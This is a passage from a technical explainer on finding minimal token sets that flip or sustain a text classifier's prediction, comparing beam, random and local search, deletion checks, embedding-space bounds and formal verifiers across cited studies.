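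Recent results also show small gains from very wide beams. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), the attack succeeded on 28 of 30 texts at a width of 10 and on all 30 at a width of 20. The average number of evaluations rose from 531 to 1,334, and reached 3,090 at a width of 35. It grew faster than the width because the search also tried more changes to each text. Cooper and colleagues, who used beam search to look for memorised text, found that increasing the width from 20 to 40 nearly doubled the running time and found only a handful of extra passages.

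### Random search and local search

Hase and colleagues found cases where a beam search did worse than testing sets at random. They gave each method 1,000 passes through a BERT classifier, forward and backward combined, to find the best set of a fixed size. The sizes ranged from 5 to 50% of the tokens, and they removed tokens by blocking attention to them.

Their beam search starts from a random set of the required size. At each step, it uses the gradient to estimate which swap of a token in the set for one outside it would improve the score most. They give the beam width as three in the main text but five in the list of tuned settings. Random search draws sets of the required size and returns the best one.

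They recommend parallel local search, which starts from ten random sets and improves each separately. At each step, it swaps a token in the set for one outside it, runs the classifier, and keeps the new set only if the score is better. If a swap produces a set that any of the ten runs has already tested, it keeps swapping until it reaches a new one. Each run gets 100 evaluations.

The table gives comprehensiveness in percentage points for ordinary classifiers.

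| Dataset | Average length | Gradient-guided beam | LIME | Random search | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 11 | 45.65 | 52.42 | 56.11 | 56.28 |
| SNLI | 24 | 73.20 | 82.18 | 87.36 | 87.95 |
| BoolQ | 120 | 46.32 | 52.02 | 55.78 | 72.78 |
| FEVER | 279 | 24.51 | 33.86 | 32.47 | 37.72 |
| MultiRC | 315 | 30.76 | 39.75 | 35.29 | 39.95 |
| Evidence Inference | 482 | 41.95 | 47.60 | 42.81 | 56.31 |

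The gradient-guided beam lost to random search in 23 of 24 comparisons, counting both measures and including the classifiers trained on perturbed texts. In the other comparison, on Evidence Inference, a dataset about the results of medical trials, it led by 0.22 points, far less than the margin of error. Local search barely beat random search on the short texts but led by 4.7 to 17 points on the others.

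Local search needs enough evaluations to improve its starting sets. When Hase and colleagues cut the budget to 250 passes per set, each of the ten runs had only 25 evaluations. Local search was then significantly better than random search in 7 of 24 comparisons and significantly worse in one. LIME had an advantage in this test because it could use a single ranking from 1,000 passes for every set size, and it often did better on comprehensiveness.

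### Why beam search did well in one test and badly in another

Zhou and Shah's beam search beat every method they compared it with, while the one by Hase and colleagues did worse than random guessing. The two searches are very different, and at least four of the differences could have affected the results.

Zhou and Shah ran the classifier on every extension, whereas Hase and colleagues used gradients to choose which to test. The results on SST-2 suggest that the gradients were a large part of the problem. A ten-token sentence has at most 252 token sets of any one size, so 1,000 passes were more than enough to test them all. Hase and colleagues' exhaustive search on SST-2 scored 56.29 points. The gradient-guided beam scored 10.6 points lower, while random search came within 0.2 points of the exhaustive result.

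Text length matters because exact scoring soon takes too many evaluations as texts get longer. On a BoolQ passage of 120 tokens, 1,000 evaluations allow exact greedy search to build sets of at most eight tokens, or 7% of the passage, and a beam of two to reach only four. Hase and colleagues needed sets of up to 60 tokens, which would take greedy search 5,430 evaluations. On Evidence Inference, greedy search would use up the 1,000 evaluations after two tokens, while the smallest set they asked for had about 25. An exact beam search could not have competed under those conditions because it could not have built sets that large.

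The searches also start from different text. Zhou and Shah's search starts with the full sentence and removes one word, so its early scores come from nearly intact text. When the task is to remove half the tokens, Hase and colleagues' search starts by removing a random half and computes its first gradient on what is left. Every set in its beam descends from that random start, so a poor start can hold back the whole search, whereas local search has ten independent starts.

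The last difference is the number of good sets. If a search may remove 60 of 120 tokens, many combinations will lower the probability a great deal, and the best of 1,000 random draws is likely to be a good one. Small flip sets can be much rarer. Suppose a text of 120 tokens has a single flip set of two. There are 7,140 pairs, so 1,000 random draws have a 14% chance of including it. A beam of seven uses 953 evaluations and is certain to find the pair if either token ranks among the best seven on its own. For a single flip set of three tokens, the chance that 1,000 random draws include it falls to 0.4%.

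Hase and colleagues' result is therefore a good reason to avoid beams guided only by gradients, and to use local search for large sets of a fixed size. It is much weaker evidence about an exact beam search for two or three tokens. Neither paper compared exact beam search with local search on the same texts, so we can only guess how much each difference contributes.

### When a wider beam does worse

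A wider beam can miss a flip set that a narrower one finds. Suppose removing $a$ lowers the predicted class's probability to 0.80, removing $d$ lowers it to 0.85, and removing any other single token lowers it less. Greedy search keeps $a$, then $ab$ at 0.70, and then finds that removing $abc$ flips the class. A beam of width two also keeps $d$. If removing $cd$ gives 0.60 and removing $de$ gives 0.62, these pairs replace $ab$ in the beam. The search then extends only $cd$ and $de$, so it never tests $abc$. Anyone who tries several widths should therefore keep the smallest flip set found at any width, rather than the one from the widest beam.

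Errors in the scores are another reason not to widen the beam indefinitely. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) analyses beam searches that rank a language model's partial solutions with an imperfect scorer. With more candidates, the top-scoring one is more likely to be overrated. Beyond a certain width, widening the beam further doesn't help. That width grows exponentially with the square of the signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the true differences between candidates relative to the random error in their scores. A slightly better scorer can therefore justify a much wider beam.

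Candidate scores contain random error when the search uses gradient estimates or a model whose outputs vary, but not when it uses probabilities from a classifier that always returns the same probability for the same text. If each score is the share of ten runs that give a certain label, its standard error can be as large as 0.16, and a beam that keeps the best of several hundred candidates will mostly keep those that scored high by chance. It is then better to use extra evaluations for more runs per candidate than for a wider beam.

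A small gap between competing scores is a warning sign that is easy to check. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* reports a test in which the top two candidates scored less than 0.1 apart in 44.3% of 2,770 selections, which made the choice between them nearly random. For a token search, the gap between the last set kept and the first one dropped is more useful. If that gap is usually smaller than the error in the scores, the search is choosing which sets to keep almost at random.

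### A procedure for choosing the width

The following procedure applies Edin and colleagues' doubling rule to flip sets.

1. Draw about 100 texts at random from those that need explaining, and fix the replacement rule and the largest set size $K$.
2. Run the search with a width of 1 and record the size of the flip set for each text. Count a failure as $K+1$.
3. Double the width and run the search again. For each text, keep the smaller of the old and new sets.
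4. Continue until the average size has hardly changed for two doublings in a row, then go back to the smallest width that reached that level.
5. On the short texts in the sample, compare the results with exhaustive search.
6. Give random search and local search the same number of evaluations and see whether they find smaller sets.

Doubling the beam width from 1 to 16, and running the search at each width, takes about twice as many evaluations as running it at 16 alone. For a text of 100 tokens and sets of up to three, a width of 16 needs at most 3,252 evaluations, and widths 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 together need at most 6,607.

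Counting each failed search as a set of size $K+1$ keeps the average set size from being misleading. If the average covers only successful searches, it may rise when a wider beam finds a three-token set in a text where the narrower beam found none, even though the result has improved.

The stopping rule can end the search for a better width too early. If a text's only flip set is a pair whose better member ranks 30th on its own, the search fails at widths of 2, 4, 8 and 16 and succeeds at 32. With a sample of 100 texts, it is less likely that every improvement appears only after the rule has stopped the search, but if many texts still have no flip set when the average settles, one or two further doublings are worth the extra computation.

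Often only a few texts benefit from a wide beam. In that case, it takes fewer evaluations to run a narrow search on every text and a wide one only where the narrow search failed or returned a large set. For example, if 20 of 100 texts need a second search and each text has 100 tokens, using a width of 4 for all 100 and then 32 for those 20 takes at most about 217,000 evaluations, compared with 640,000 for a width of 32 on every text.

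The exhaustive check is quick on texts of about 20 tokens. If beam search misses the minimum on many texts this short, it will probably do worse on longer ones. Finding the minimum on short texts is weaker evidence about long ones, because a beam of eight keeps eight of the 20 single tokens in a short text but only eight of 500 in a long one. Some long texts can also be checked exhaustively if only pairs are tested. A text of 500 tokens has 124,750 pairs, which take about 21 minutes to test at 100 texts a second. If this finds a pair that beam search missed, the rank of the pair's better member among the single tokens is the smallest beam width that would have found it.

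The comparison with random and local search works best when those methods look for a flip set one token smaller than the one beam search found, using the same number of evaluations. If beam search found a set of four tokens after 2,000 evaluations, the other methods each get 2,000 evaluations to find a set of three. Local search can replace a token it chose early, which beam search never does, so it may find a smaller set even when widening the beam doesn't. If local search finds smaller sets in more than a few texts, it is better to run both methods and keep the smaller set.

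## Limiting the size of the set and checking that every token is needed

Beam search needs a maximum set size, $K$, at which it stops even if it hasn't found a flip set. A small $K$ leaves many texts without one, but with a large $K$ the search may return more words than a reader can use. At any size, the set may also include tokens that aren't necessary for the flip.

### Choosing the largest size

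The budget sets one limit. Turning the earlier count of evaluations round, a beam of width $B$ on a text of $n$ tokens can use $M$ evaluations to reach sets of about

$$k \approx 1 + \frac{M-n}{Bn}$$

tokens. With a width of five and 5,000 evaluations, the search can reach sets of 11 tokens in a text of 100, but only sets of two in a text of 500.

The other limit is how much a reader can take in. Martens and Provost allowed 30 words in most of their tests. Ramon, Martens and colleagues, in *A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020), kept that limit because they doubted whether larger sets are useful. Thirty words is a lot, but a long list can still be informative. One of Martens and Provost's sets had 35 words, including "nudity", "explicit" and "hardcore", and it strongly suggested that a human labeller had wrongly marked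 the page as harmless. But Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), point out that nobody can consider hundreds of tokens at once, even if the set is the smallest possible.

A sufficient set can be too small to help a reader. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) describes a test in which people tried to predict a classifier's label for film reviews from extracts. Their accuracy was 0.61 with extracts of 10% of the text, chosen by a model trained for the purpose, and 0.63 with random ones. The benefit of longer extracts began to level off only at about 40% of the text. Small size matters less for flip sets, because a reader can see them highlighted in the full text. A person probably also needs the surrounding sentences to make sense of a sufficient set of three words, even though the classifier doesn't.

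It helps to run the search on a sample of texts with the largest $K$ the budget allows, then check how many more texts have a flip set each time $K$ increases by one. More than half of Martens and Provost's web pages had a flip set of fewer than 24 words, and almost all had one of fewer than 36. When the search reaches $K$ without a flip, they suggest showing the best partial set. Readers still learn, for example, that removing ten words lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.62.

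### What a found set proves about the minimum

A flip set of $k$ tokens proves that the minimum size is at most $k$. Proving that the minimum is exactly $k$ requires ruling out every smaller set.

Beam search tests each token on its own before it tests any pair, so if it returns a flip set of one or two tokens, no smaller flip set exists, provided the search covered the whole text and not just a shortlist. This isn't guaranteed for sets of three or more, because the search skips most pairs. In a text of 100 tokens, a beam of five tests at most 495 of the 4,950 pairs. Testing the rest takes about 45 seconds at 100 texts a second. If the search returned five tokens, ruling out every set of up to four would take more than 11 hours at the same speed.

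A partial proof of minimality is often enough. If beam search finds a set of five tokens and a separate run rules out all the pairs, the smallest set has between three and five tokens.

Bassan and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a flip set within any bounded multiple of the minimum size for every neural network, even when the replacement values come from a single example. The outlook is better for some other classifiers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes solvers that encode the classifier as a set of constraints and return a provably smallest change, and reports that they have been particularly successful with ensembles of decision trees.

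### The deletion check

It is much easier to check whether a set contains a token it doesn't need.

1. Put one token of the set back into the text, leave the others perturbed, and run the classifier. Do this for each token in turn.
2. If the original class returns every time, stop.
3. Otherwise, at least one smaller set still flips the class. Keep the one that leaves the original class with the lowest probability, and go back to step 1.

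In the four-token example, greedy search returned $abc$. Putting back $c$ leaves $ab$ perturbed, and putting back $b$ leaves $ac$. Both restore the original class, with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.72. Putting back $a$ leaves $bc$, which lowers that probability to 0.40 and still flips the class, so the check drops $a$. Neither $b$ nor $c$ flips the class alone, so the check ends with $bc$. Greedy search had already tested all of these sets except $bc$, so a program that stores its results needs only one new evaluation.

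Checking that every token in a set of $k$ is needed takes at most $k(k+1)/2 - 1$ evaluations, which is 464 for a set of 30. The check has to start again each time it removes a token, because a token that was necessary in the larger set may not be necessary in the smaller one.

Programmers use the same test to shrink a file that crashes a program. In Zeller's method, delta debugging, a result is "1-minimal" if removing any single piece makes the failure disappear. His algorithm tries to remove large chunks first, then smaller ones. That would also suit large flip sets, such as those found by removing words in order of importance until the class changes.

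### Why the check can miss a smaller set

Passing the check doesn't prove that a set is minimal. The contrived sentence "It is not true that I did not say it was not good" means that the writer did say it was not good, so a classifier that follows the logic outputs "negative". Deleting any one "not" makes the sentence positive, as does deleting all three, which leaves "It is true that I did say it was good". Deleting any two keeps it negative.

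The three words together are therefore a flip set, and they pass the deletion check because putting any one of them back restores the original class. Yet each "not" is a flip set by itself. The check misses this because it tests only pairs of the three words, and a pair may not flip the class even when one of its words does so alone.

This couldn't happen if perturbing more tokens never undid a flip. Every smaller set lies inside one of the sets that the check tests, so if none of those caused a flip, no smaller set would either. That condition holds in the logic-based literature, where a perturbed token may take any value, including its original one, but not with a fixed replacement rule. Bassan and colleagues show that deleting one input at a time doesn't always end in a minimal set when the set explains a single prediction and only has to work with a given probability.

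A full beam search would never return the three "nots", because it would stop at sets of one token. Any three-token set it returns that passes the check is minimal, since the check covers the pairs and the search has already ruled out the single tokens. A four-token set can pass the check without being minimal, because the check covers only the four sets of three, and one of the six pairs might flip the class without the search having tested it.

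Lecture notes from the University of Washington define a stricter standard, "n-minimal", which requires that removing any $n$ or fewer pieces makes the failure disappear. For a small set of tokens, one can test every smaller non-empty subset. A set of five tokens has 30 of these, and a set of ten has 1,022, which take about ten seconds to test at 100 texts a second. A set of 20 has over a million, so testing only the 210 ways to remove one or two tokens is a reasonable compromise.

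Even a full test of the subsets does not cover sets that include other tokens. In the review where "superb" alone was a minimum sufficient set, {not, bad} was also minimal, and removing tokens from one set could not have produced the other.

### How many words a flip takes

Zhou and Shah give the clearest figures for short texts. They used a RoBERTa classifier on film-review sentences averaging 19 words, and removed words in the order each method gave.

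| Order of removal | First word flips the class (%) | Words removed before a flip (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 25.0 | 25.2 |
| LIME | 25.5 | 28.1 |
| SHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 23.0 | 36.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 26.4 | 40.6 |
| Size of the gradient | 10.5 | 54.5 |
| Random | 3.4 | 72.3 |

Since no single word does better than the one with the highest leave-one-out score, 73.6% of the sentences need at least two words, and the average minimum is at least 1.7 words. The beam search order gives an upper limit of roughly a quarter of the sentence, or about five words. The true average lies between these limits and could be well below five, since Zhou and Shah weren't searching for the smallest flip set.

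These averages depend on how a paper counts texts that never flip. Zhou and Shah count them as 100%, while Serrano and Smith leave them out. If 80 out of 100 texts flip after losing 20% of their words and the other 20 never flip, the average is 36% under the first convention and 20% under the second. An average is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the convention and the share of texts that never flipped.

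Only texts in the default class, the one the classifier gives to an empty text, can keep their class until every word is removed. If that class is "negative", every positive review flips by the time its last word is removed, while a negative review flips only if the classifier labels some partial version of it positive. The average therefore depends partly on the mix of positive and negative texts, so it is better to report the two classes separately. Running the classifier once on the empty text shows which class is likely to contain texts that never flip.

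Serrano and Smith removed items from a network's attention layer in order of importance, and for some models the typical text kept its class until almost no items were left. They suspect that the recurrent networks they tested, an older type that reads a text word by word, had spread the evidence from a few words across many items. Removing the words themselves might have flipped the class much sooner.

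### Martens and Provost's search for minimal word sets

Martens and Provost look for minimal flip sets. They treat a document as a collection of distinct words, so removing a word removes every occurrence of it.

1. Remove each word on its own and run the classifier. Record any word that flips the class, and put the others on a list with their scores.
2. Take the set on the list that has moved the score furthest towards a flip, and extend it by each other word in the document.
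3. Discard any extension that contains a set already recorded, since it can't be minimal.
4. Run the classifier on the remaining extensions. Record those that flip the class and add the others to the list.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, by default 30 times.

Removing more words usually moves the score further, so the search tends to keep extending the same set, much as greedy search does. A variant that looks only for the smallest sets discards any set larger than the smallest found so far.

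They also tried two ways of improving the results. The first checks whether part of a recorded set is enough, and it never found a set that needed trimming. The second replaces two words of a set with one new word, three with two, and so on. They dropped it because it saved one word in fewer than 1% of cases and took up to two hours per set. Their classifiers were support vector machines, an older method, and used only word counts, so the classifiers couldn't tell which word a "not" belonged to. The trimming step is more likely to matter in a neural network that can.

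With a limit of 30 words, the search explained 84% of the web pages for a linear classifier, and the smallest set averaged 15.1 words. For a non-linear classifier, it explained 82%, with an average of 11.1 words. Finding the first set took about three seconds with the linear classifier and almost three minutes with the non-linear one, mainly because the non-linear classifier was slower to run. Pages that the linear classifier had wrongly labelled as adult needed fewer words (9.2) than those it had labelled correctly (15.3), which is useful because developers most want to explain the errors.

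Ramon and colleagues found much smaller sets with the same kind of search, with a median of one or two words on two collections of tweets and one of newsgroup posts. Length doesn't explain the difference, because the newsgroup posts averaged over 60 distinct words, while one of Martens and Provost's pages had only 36 and still needed six. The web pages probably contained more redundant evidence, since a classifier keeps labeling a page full of adult terms "adult" until most of them are removed.

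Their version stopped at the first flip set, after 50 rounds, or after five minutes. They warn that a search cut short may return sets that aren't minimal, so the deletion check is worth running on its results. The limit on rounds also caused failures, because for some non-linear classifiers, removing any single input left the score unchanged and the search had to pick one at random. On data about Facebook likes, the search explained 70% of a neural network's predictions, compared with 94% for removing inputs in LIME's order.

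### Carter and colleagues' collection of sufficient sets

Carter and colleagues look for several sufficient sets that have no token in common, each with a score of at least the threshold $\tau$. (They mask a word by giving it the average of all the word embeddings, because deletion and a zero vector changed the predictions more.)

1. Confirm that the full text reaches $\tau$ and that the fully masked text does not.
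2. Find one sufficient set with the backward search described earlier, which masks every token in turn and then restores them in reverse order until the score reaches $\tau$.
3. Mask that set for good. If the rest of the text still reaches $\tau$, repeat step 2 on the rest to find the next set. If it doesn't, stop.

Every set found this way passes the deletion check without further evaluations. When only the tokens in this set remained unmasked, the search masked the one it would later restore last, because masking it left the highest score. That score was below $\tau$, or the search would have stopped restoring tokens earlier, so masking any other token in the set would also have left a score below $\tau$. But the set may still contain a smaller sufficient set, for the same reason as with the three "nots".

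The procedure returns three one-word sets for "great, superb and beautiful", where any one adjective is enough for the classifier, and one two-word set for "not bad", where the classifier needs both words. The number of sets therefore shows whether the decision depends on several separate pieces of evidence or on a single combination.

Masking all the returned sets together always brings the score below $\tau$, so their union is a flip set for the decision "the score reaches $\tau$". The union is usually larger than necessary. For example, if the two sufficient sets are $\{a, b\}$ and $\{c, d\}$, masking just $a$ and $c$ may be enough, because it removes a token from each set. Running the deletion check on the union takes little compute and can give a smaller flip set.

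The collection doesn't include every sufficient set. If $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, c\}$ are both sufficient, the procedure returns only one of them, because they share $a$. Carter and colleagues chose this restriction to limit both the computation and the number of sets. The search still takes many evaluations. In a text of 100 tokens, finding a first set of four tokens takes 5,050 evaluations, and finding a second set takes another 4,656.

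In tests of the method on beer reviews with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, the median sufficient set was 3.9% of the text, and the largest was 17.3%. Restoring words in LIME's order until the score reached the same threshold gave a median of 7.2% and a maximum of 84.0%. Most reviews had only one or two sufficient sets. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) later applied the method to newer language models that work with code.

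### Reporting several equally small sets

Several flip sets often tie for the smallest size. Martens and Provost found an average of 12 per page with the linear classifier and 18 with the non-linear one. The true averages may be higher, because the search stopped extending sets once it had found ten or more.

Many of these sets are nearly identical. For one page, the first three sets all contained "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "bdsm" and "adult", and differed only in the sixth word, which was "enter", "erotica" or "kinky". Such overlap would be expected, because the search tries every possible last word for the same partial set. It is clearest to report these sets as the five shared words plus any one of the other three, since listing them as three explanations would suggest more variety than there is.

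Sets with no words in common should be reported separately rather than merged into one list of important words, because each is a different way to change the decision. In the earlier sentence, for example, each "not" flips the class alone, but any two together do not.

If there is room for only one set, it should be chosen by a fixed rule, such as taking the set that leaves the original class with the lowest probability. Choosing the set that looks most sensible would hide the odd ones, which are often the most useful for debugging.

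*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* calls one edit "more minimal" than another if it preserves more of the original text, and states that it does not claim to have found the smallest possible edit. Beam search results should be worded just as carefully. For example, a report could say, "The smallest flip set found has four words, and no single word or pair flips the class. The search used deletion, with width 8 and maximum size 10." Readers would then know that the minimum is three or four words, and how to repeat the search.

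## Setting a bound in embedding space and proving that a set holds within it

The tests so far make one specific change to a perturbed token, such as masking or deleting it. A perturbation bound instead limits how far the token's embedding may move, and the test covers every position within that limit. A program can then sometimes prove that no allowed change affects the predicted class. But each candidate set takes far more computation to test, and an unrealistic bound makes the proof less informative.

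Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, prefer small perturbations because replacing features with any fixed value introduces a bias. A method that blacks out parts of an image tends to overlook a dark dog, since blacking out dark pixels changes little. Replacing token embeddings with a zero vector creates the same kind of bias in text, because it moves some embeddings much further than others.

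### Two kinds of bound

The simplest bound is a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the token's embedding $x_i$:

$$\{z : \|z - x_i\|_p \le \epsilon\}$$

With $p = 2$, the embedding may move a straight-line distance of up to $\epsilon$. With $p = \infty$, each of its coordinates may change by up to $\epsilon$, which can allow a much larger move for the same $\epsilon$. In an embedding with 128 coordinates, for example, changing every coordinate by 0.002 moves it a straight-line distance of about 0.023.

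The other common bound is the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains the embeddings of the token and its $q$ nearest words. (Papers usually call this number $k$, which here means the size of a set.) Suppose that embeddings have two coordinates, the token is at (0, 0), and its neighbours are at (1, 0.2) and (0.3, 1). The box runs from 0 to 1 in both directions. It contains all three words, but also the corner (1, 1), where there may be no word.

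A ball has the same radius for every token, although some words have much closer neighbours than others. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) replaced tokens in film reviews with their nearest neighbours in BERT's vocabulary. Rare words moved further than common ones, and the smallest moves mostly came from punctuation and numbers. A radius that lets a comma become another punctuation mark may therefore be too small to let a rare adjective become any other word. A box avoids this problem because it grows until it contains $q$ words.

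With either bound, $S$ is a flip set if some allowed move of its tokens changes the class while the other tokens stay fixed. It is a sufficient set if no allowed move of the tokens outside $S$ changes the class. Since a token may stay where it is, passing the deletion check from the previous section now proves that a set is minimal.

### Searching for the worst move

Under a fixed replacement rule, one model evaluation tests a set. With a bound, each set needs a search of its own for the move that does most damage to the predicted class. Hsieh and colleagues score a set by the size of the smallest move that flips the class:

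$$\epsilon^*_S = \min_\delta \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\max_y f(x+\delta)_y \neq \hat{y} \ \text{ and } \ \delta_i = 0 \text{ for } i \notin S$$

Here $x$ stands for the text's embeddings and $\delta$ for the change to them. A low score means that a small change to these tokens' embeddings is enough to flip the prediction, so a search for flip sets looks for low scores. A search for sufficient sets looks for a high score on the tokens outside the set.

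Projected gradient descent is the usual way to look for such a move. It moves the embeddings slightly in the direction that most lowers the predicted class's score, brings them back inside the bound if they have left it, and repeats. To restrict the move to $S$, the program resets the changes to all other tokens' embeddings to zero after every step.

Each gradient step of the attack needs a forward pass and a backward pass. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked a small BERT model from five starting points with 30 steps each, and also tried 2,000 random samples. With only the 150 gradient steps per set, a beam search that tests 5,485 sets in a 500-token text would need about 823,000 forward passes and as many backward passes. At 100 a second, the forward passes alone would take over two hours. Fixing the radius and ranking the sets by the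 lowest probability the attack reaches is faster than finding the smallest radius for each set.

If the attack flips the class, $S$ is a flip set within the bound, and one more evaluation confirms it. A failed attack doesn't rule this out, because the gradient may have missed a move that flips the class. For the same reason, the smallest flipping move found is only an upper limit on $\epsilon^*_S$. The beam's ranking also becomes less accurate, since the beam can drop a set just because its attack got stuck.

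Hsieh and colleagues tried two searches over sets, an ordinary greedy search and Greedy-AS. Greedy-AS draws random subsets of the tokens not yet chosen, adds each subset to the current set, and scores the result. It then fits a linear model to those scores and adds the token with the best coefficient. This measures each token's effect in combination with others, much as CLOSS does, but scoring each sampled subset requires a separate attack.

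The test used 100 questions from Yahoo! Answers and a recurrent network that sorted them into ten topics with 71% accuracy. The table gives the area under the curve of the smallest move in embedding space that flips the prediction, plotted against the size of the token set.

| Ranking of tokens | Moving the top tokens (lower is better) | Moving the other tokens (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 2.41 | 2.13 |
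| Size of the gradient | 2.91 | 1.97 |
| Leave-one-out | 4.04 | 1.74 |
| Random | 7.64 | 1.71 |

Greedy-AS optimises these measures, so its lead is expected. Leave-one-out did surprisingly poorly, barely beating a random order on the second measure. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that the gradient does better because it doesn't require a replacement value, whereas their version of leave-one-out used a zero vector. Greedy-AS also did best on a test it hadn't optimised, which replaced the top tokens with random word vectors.

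### What a verifier proves

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network predicts the same class everywhere in a region. One simple method is to pass ranges of values through the network instead of single values. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy network that has three inputs and gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46. The second and third inputs are fixed, and the first can take any value from 0 to 1. The score of class 1 then stays between 15 and 22, and that of class 2 between 46 and 55. These ranges don't overlap, so class 2 always scores higher, and the two fixed inputs are a sufficient set.

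If the ranges overlap, the class may or may not change. Ranges computed this way are often too wide because they ignore that neurons' values rise and fall together. A complete verifier keeps dividing the problem until it finds a proof or a counterexample, which can take exponential time. An incomplete one is faster but sometimes returns "unknown".

A flip set needs no verifier, because a successful attack proves it. For a sufficient set, beam search can use attacks to find a promising candidate, and a verifier then checks only that one. This limits the use of verifiers, which Hsieh and colleagues decided against because they were slow and their limits were often loose. Proving that a sufficient set of five tokens is also minimal takes five more checks, each letting one of the five move along with the tokens outside the set. If any of these checks ends in "unknown", the set may be larger than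 necessary.

### Finding the smallest set with hitting sets

La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, went further and looked for a provably minimum sufficient set, which they call an optimal robust explanation. Their method can give words different weights and look for the set with the lowest total weight. With equal weights, it finds the set with the fewest words.

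Their first algorithm uses the fact that a sufficient set shares at least one token with every flip set. A set "hits" a list of sets if it shares a token with each of them. The algorithm works as follows.

1. Start with an empty list of flip sets.
2. Find the smallest set of tokens that hits every flip set on the list. At first, this is the empty set.
3. Fix those tokens, let all the others move within the bound, and ask the verifier whether the class can change.
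4. If it can't, return the set.
5. If it can, the verifier supplies a counterexample. Add the tokens that moved in it to the list as a new flip set, and go back to step 2.

The set it returns is a minimum because every sufficient set has to hit the whole list, and no smaller set does so.

Suppose that in the invented review "Not bad overall", moving either "not" or "bad" can flip the class, but moving "overall" alone can't. The search might go like this.

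| Tokens held fixed | Can the class change? | Flip set added to the list |
|---|---|---|
| none | yes | not, bad, overall |
| overall | yes | not, bad |
| not | yes | bad, overall |
| bad | yes | not, overall |
| not, bad | no | – |

After the fourth check, no single word hits all the flip sets on the list, so the algorithm moves on to pairs. Every pair hits all of them, and the algorithm happens to try the right pair first.

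Most of the counterexamples in the table move words that didn't need to move, which makes the search longer. If the first two had been {not} and {bad}, the only smallest set to hit both would have been {not, bad}, and the search would have ended sooner. To shorten it, La Malfa and colleagues added a step that runs many quick attacks on a few words at a time and puts the resulting small flip sets on the list. This cut the time for the two-word review "insanely hilarious!" from 88 to 9 seconds. A tweet that the original algorithm hadn't explained after two hours took less than three minutes.

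Their second algorithm looks for the largest set of words that can all move without changing the class, and the remaining words are the explanation. It adds words to this set one at a time and abandons a branch when that branch can no longer beat the best set found. Neither algorithm was always faster. The second explained one tweet in under half a second, compared with 25 minutes for the first, but took over 15 minutes on another tweet that the first explained in less than three.

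### What the proofs covered

La Malfa and colleagues used 40 texts from each of three sources: film-review sentences from SST, tweets, and longer film reviews from IMDb. The longest texts had 100 words. They deliberately included strongly worded texts and difficult ones with double negations, so the sample wasn't random. The networks had at most 20,000 parameters, and the researchers chose embeddings with only five coordinates, partly to keep verification manageable. Of the two verifiers they used, Marabou was fast on fully connected networks but needed a lot of memory for convolutional ones, where Neurify was more efficient.

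A larger bound made the sets larger and the running times much longer. With balls, the average explanation grew from 5 words at $\epsilon = 0.01$ to 7.5 at $\epsilon = 0.1$. The hitting-set algorithm's running time rose from about a minute to an hour and the other algorithm's from eight seconds to 42 minutes, though times varied greatly between texts. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest explanation at 0.1 was the whole review, which is correct but uninformative. La Malfa and colleagues expect the same result for most texts if there is no bound.

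Most of the experiments used boxes because $q$ was easier to interpret and verification was faster. Boxes also made it possible to check sets from Anchors, a method that accepts a set when the class stays the same in most of a sample of random replacements (the share in which it does is called "precision"). The boxes covered 15 neighbours for the fully connected networks and 25 for the convolutional ones.

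| Network | Texts | Average precision of the Anchors sets | Provably sufficient within the boxes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | SST | 0.996 | 12.5 |
| Fully connected | Twitter | 0.975 | 7.5 |
| Convolutional | SST | 0.995 | 0 |
| Convolutional | Twitter | 0.971 | 5.4 |

The low figures are surprising because the boxes were small compared with the range of replacements that Anchors samples. But a set can hold under 99.6% of random replacements and still fail for one carefully chosen move within the box, which may end at a point where there is no word. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that Anchors was never meant to guarantee that a set holds everywhere in a box. The percentages are also rough, since each row covers about 40 texts and 12.5% is only five of them.

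If a set fails, the same algorithms can keep its words and find the fewest extra words that make it provably sufficient. They can also exclude certain words, which is useful in an audit. If no sufficient set exists without the names in a review, moving only the names' embeddings within the bound can change the class. Testing this takes only one check, with the names free to vary and every other word fixed.

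Such a finding still depends on the size of the box. La Malfa and colleagues give a review that mentions Salma Hayek and Julie Taymor as one example of bias. The box around each word in that example covered the word's 375 nearest neighbours. In an embedding with five coordinates, a box that large may include words that have little to do with names, so the flip is weak evidence that the classifier's prediction depends on who made the film.

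### Calibrating the bound

To interpret a radius, one needs to know how far apart the words are in embedding space. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from each token to its nearest neighbour in BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. They defined distance as the largest difference in any coordinate. The smallest nearest-neighbour distance was 0.030 and the median was 0.106. For 80% of the tokens, the distance was between 0.072 and 0.134.

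They used radii of 0.001 and 0.002, 3 to 7% of the smallest distance between tokens and 1 to 2% of the median, so no token can turn into another. At 0.002, they certified the predicted class for 95 of 100 film-review sentences with every token free to move, in 0.7 seconds per sentence. This covers slight shifts in the embeddings, which an attacker with access to the model's internals could make. It does not cover swapping "superb" for "great", let alone deleting or masking the word. Zhang and colleagues state that word changes are outside the scope of their method.

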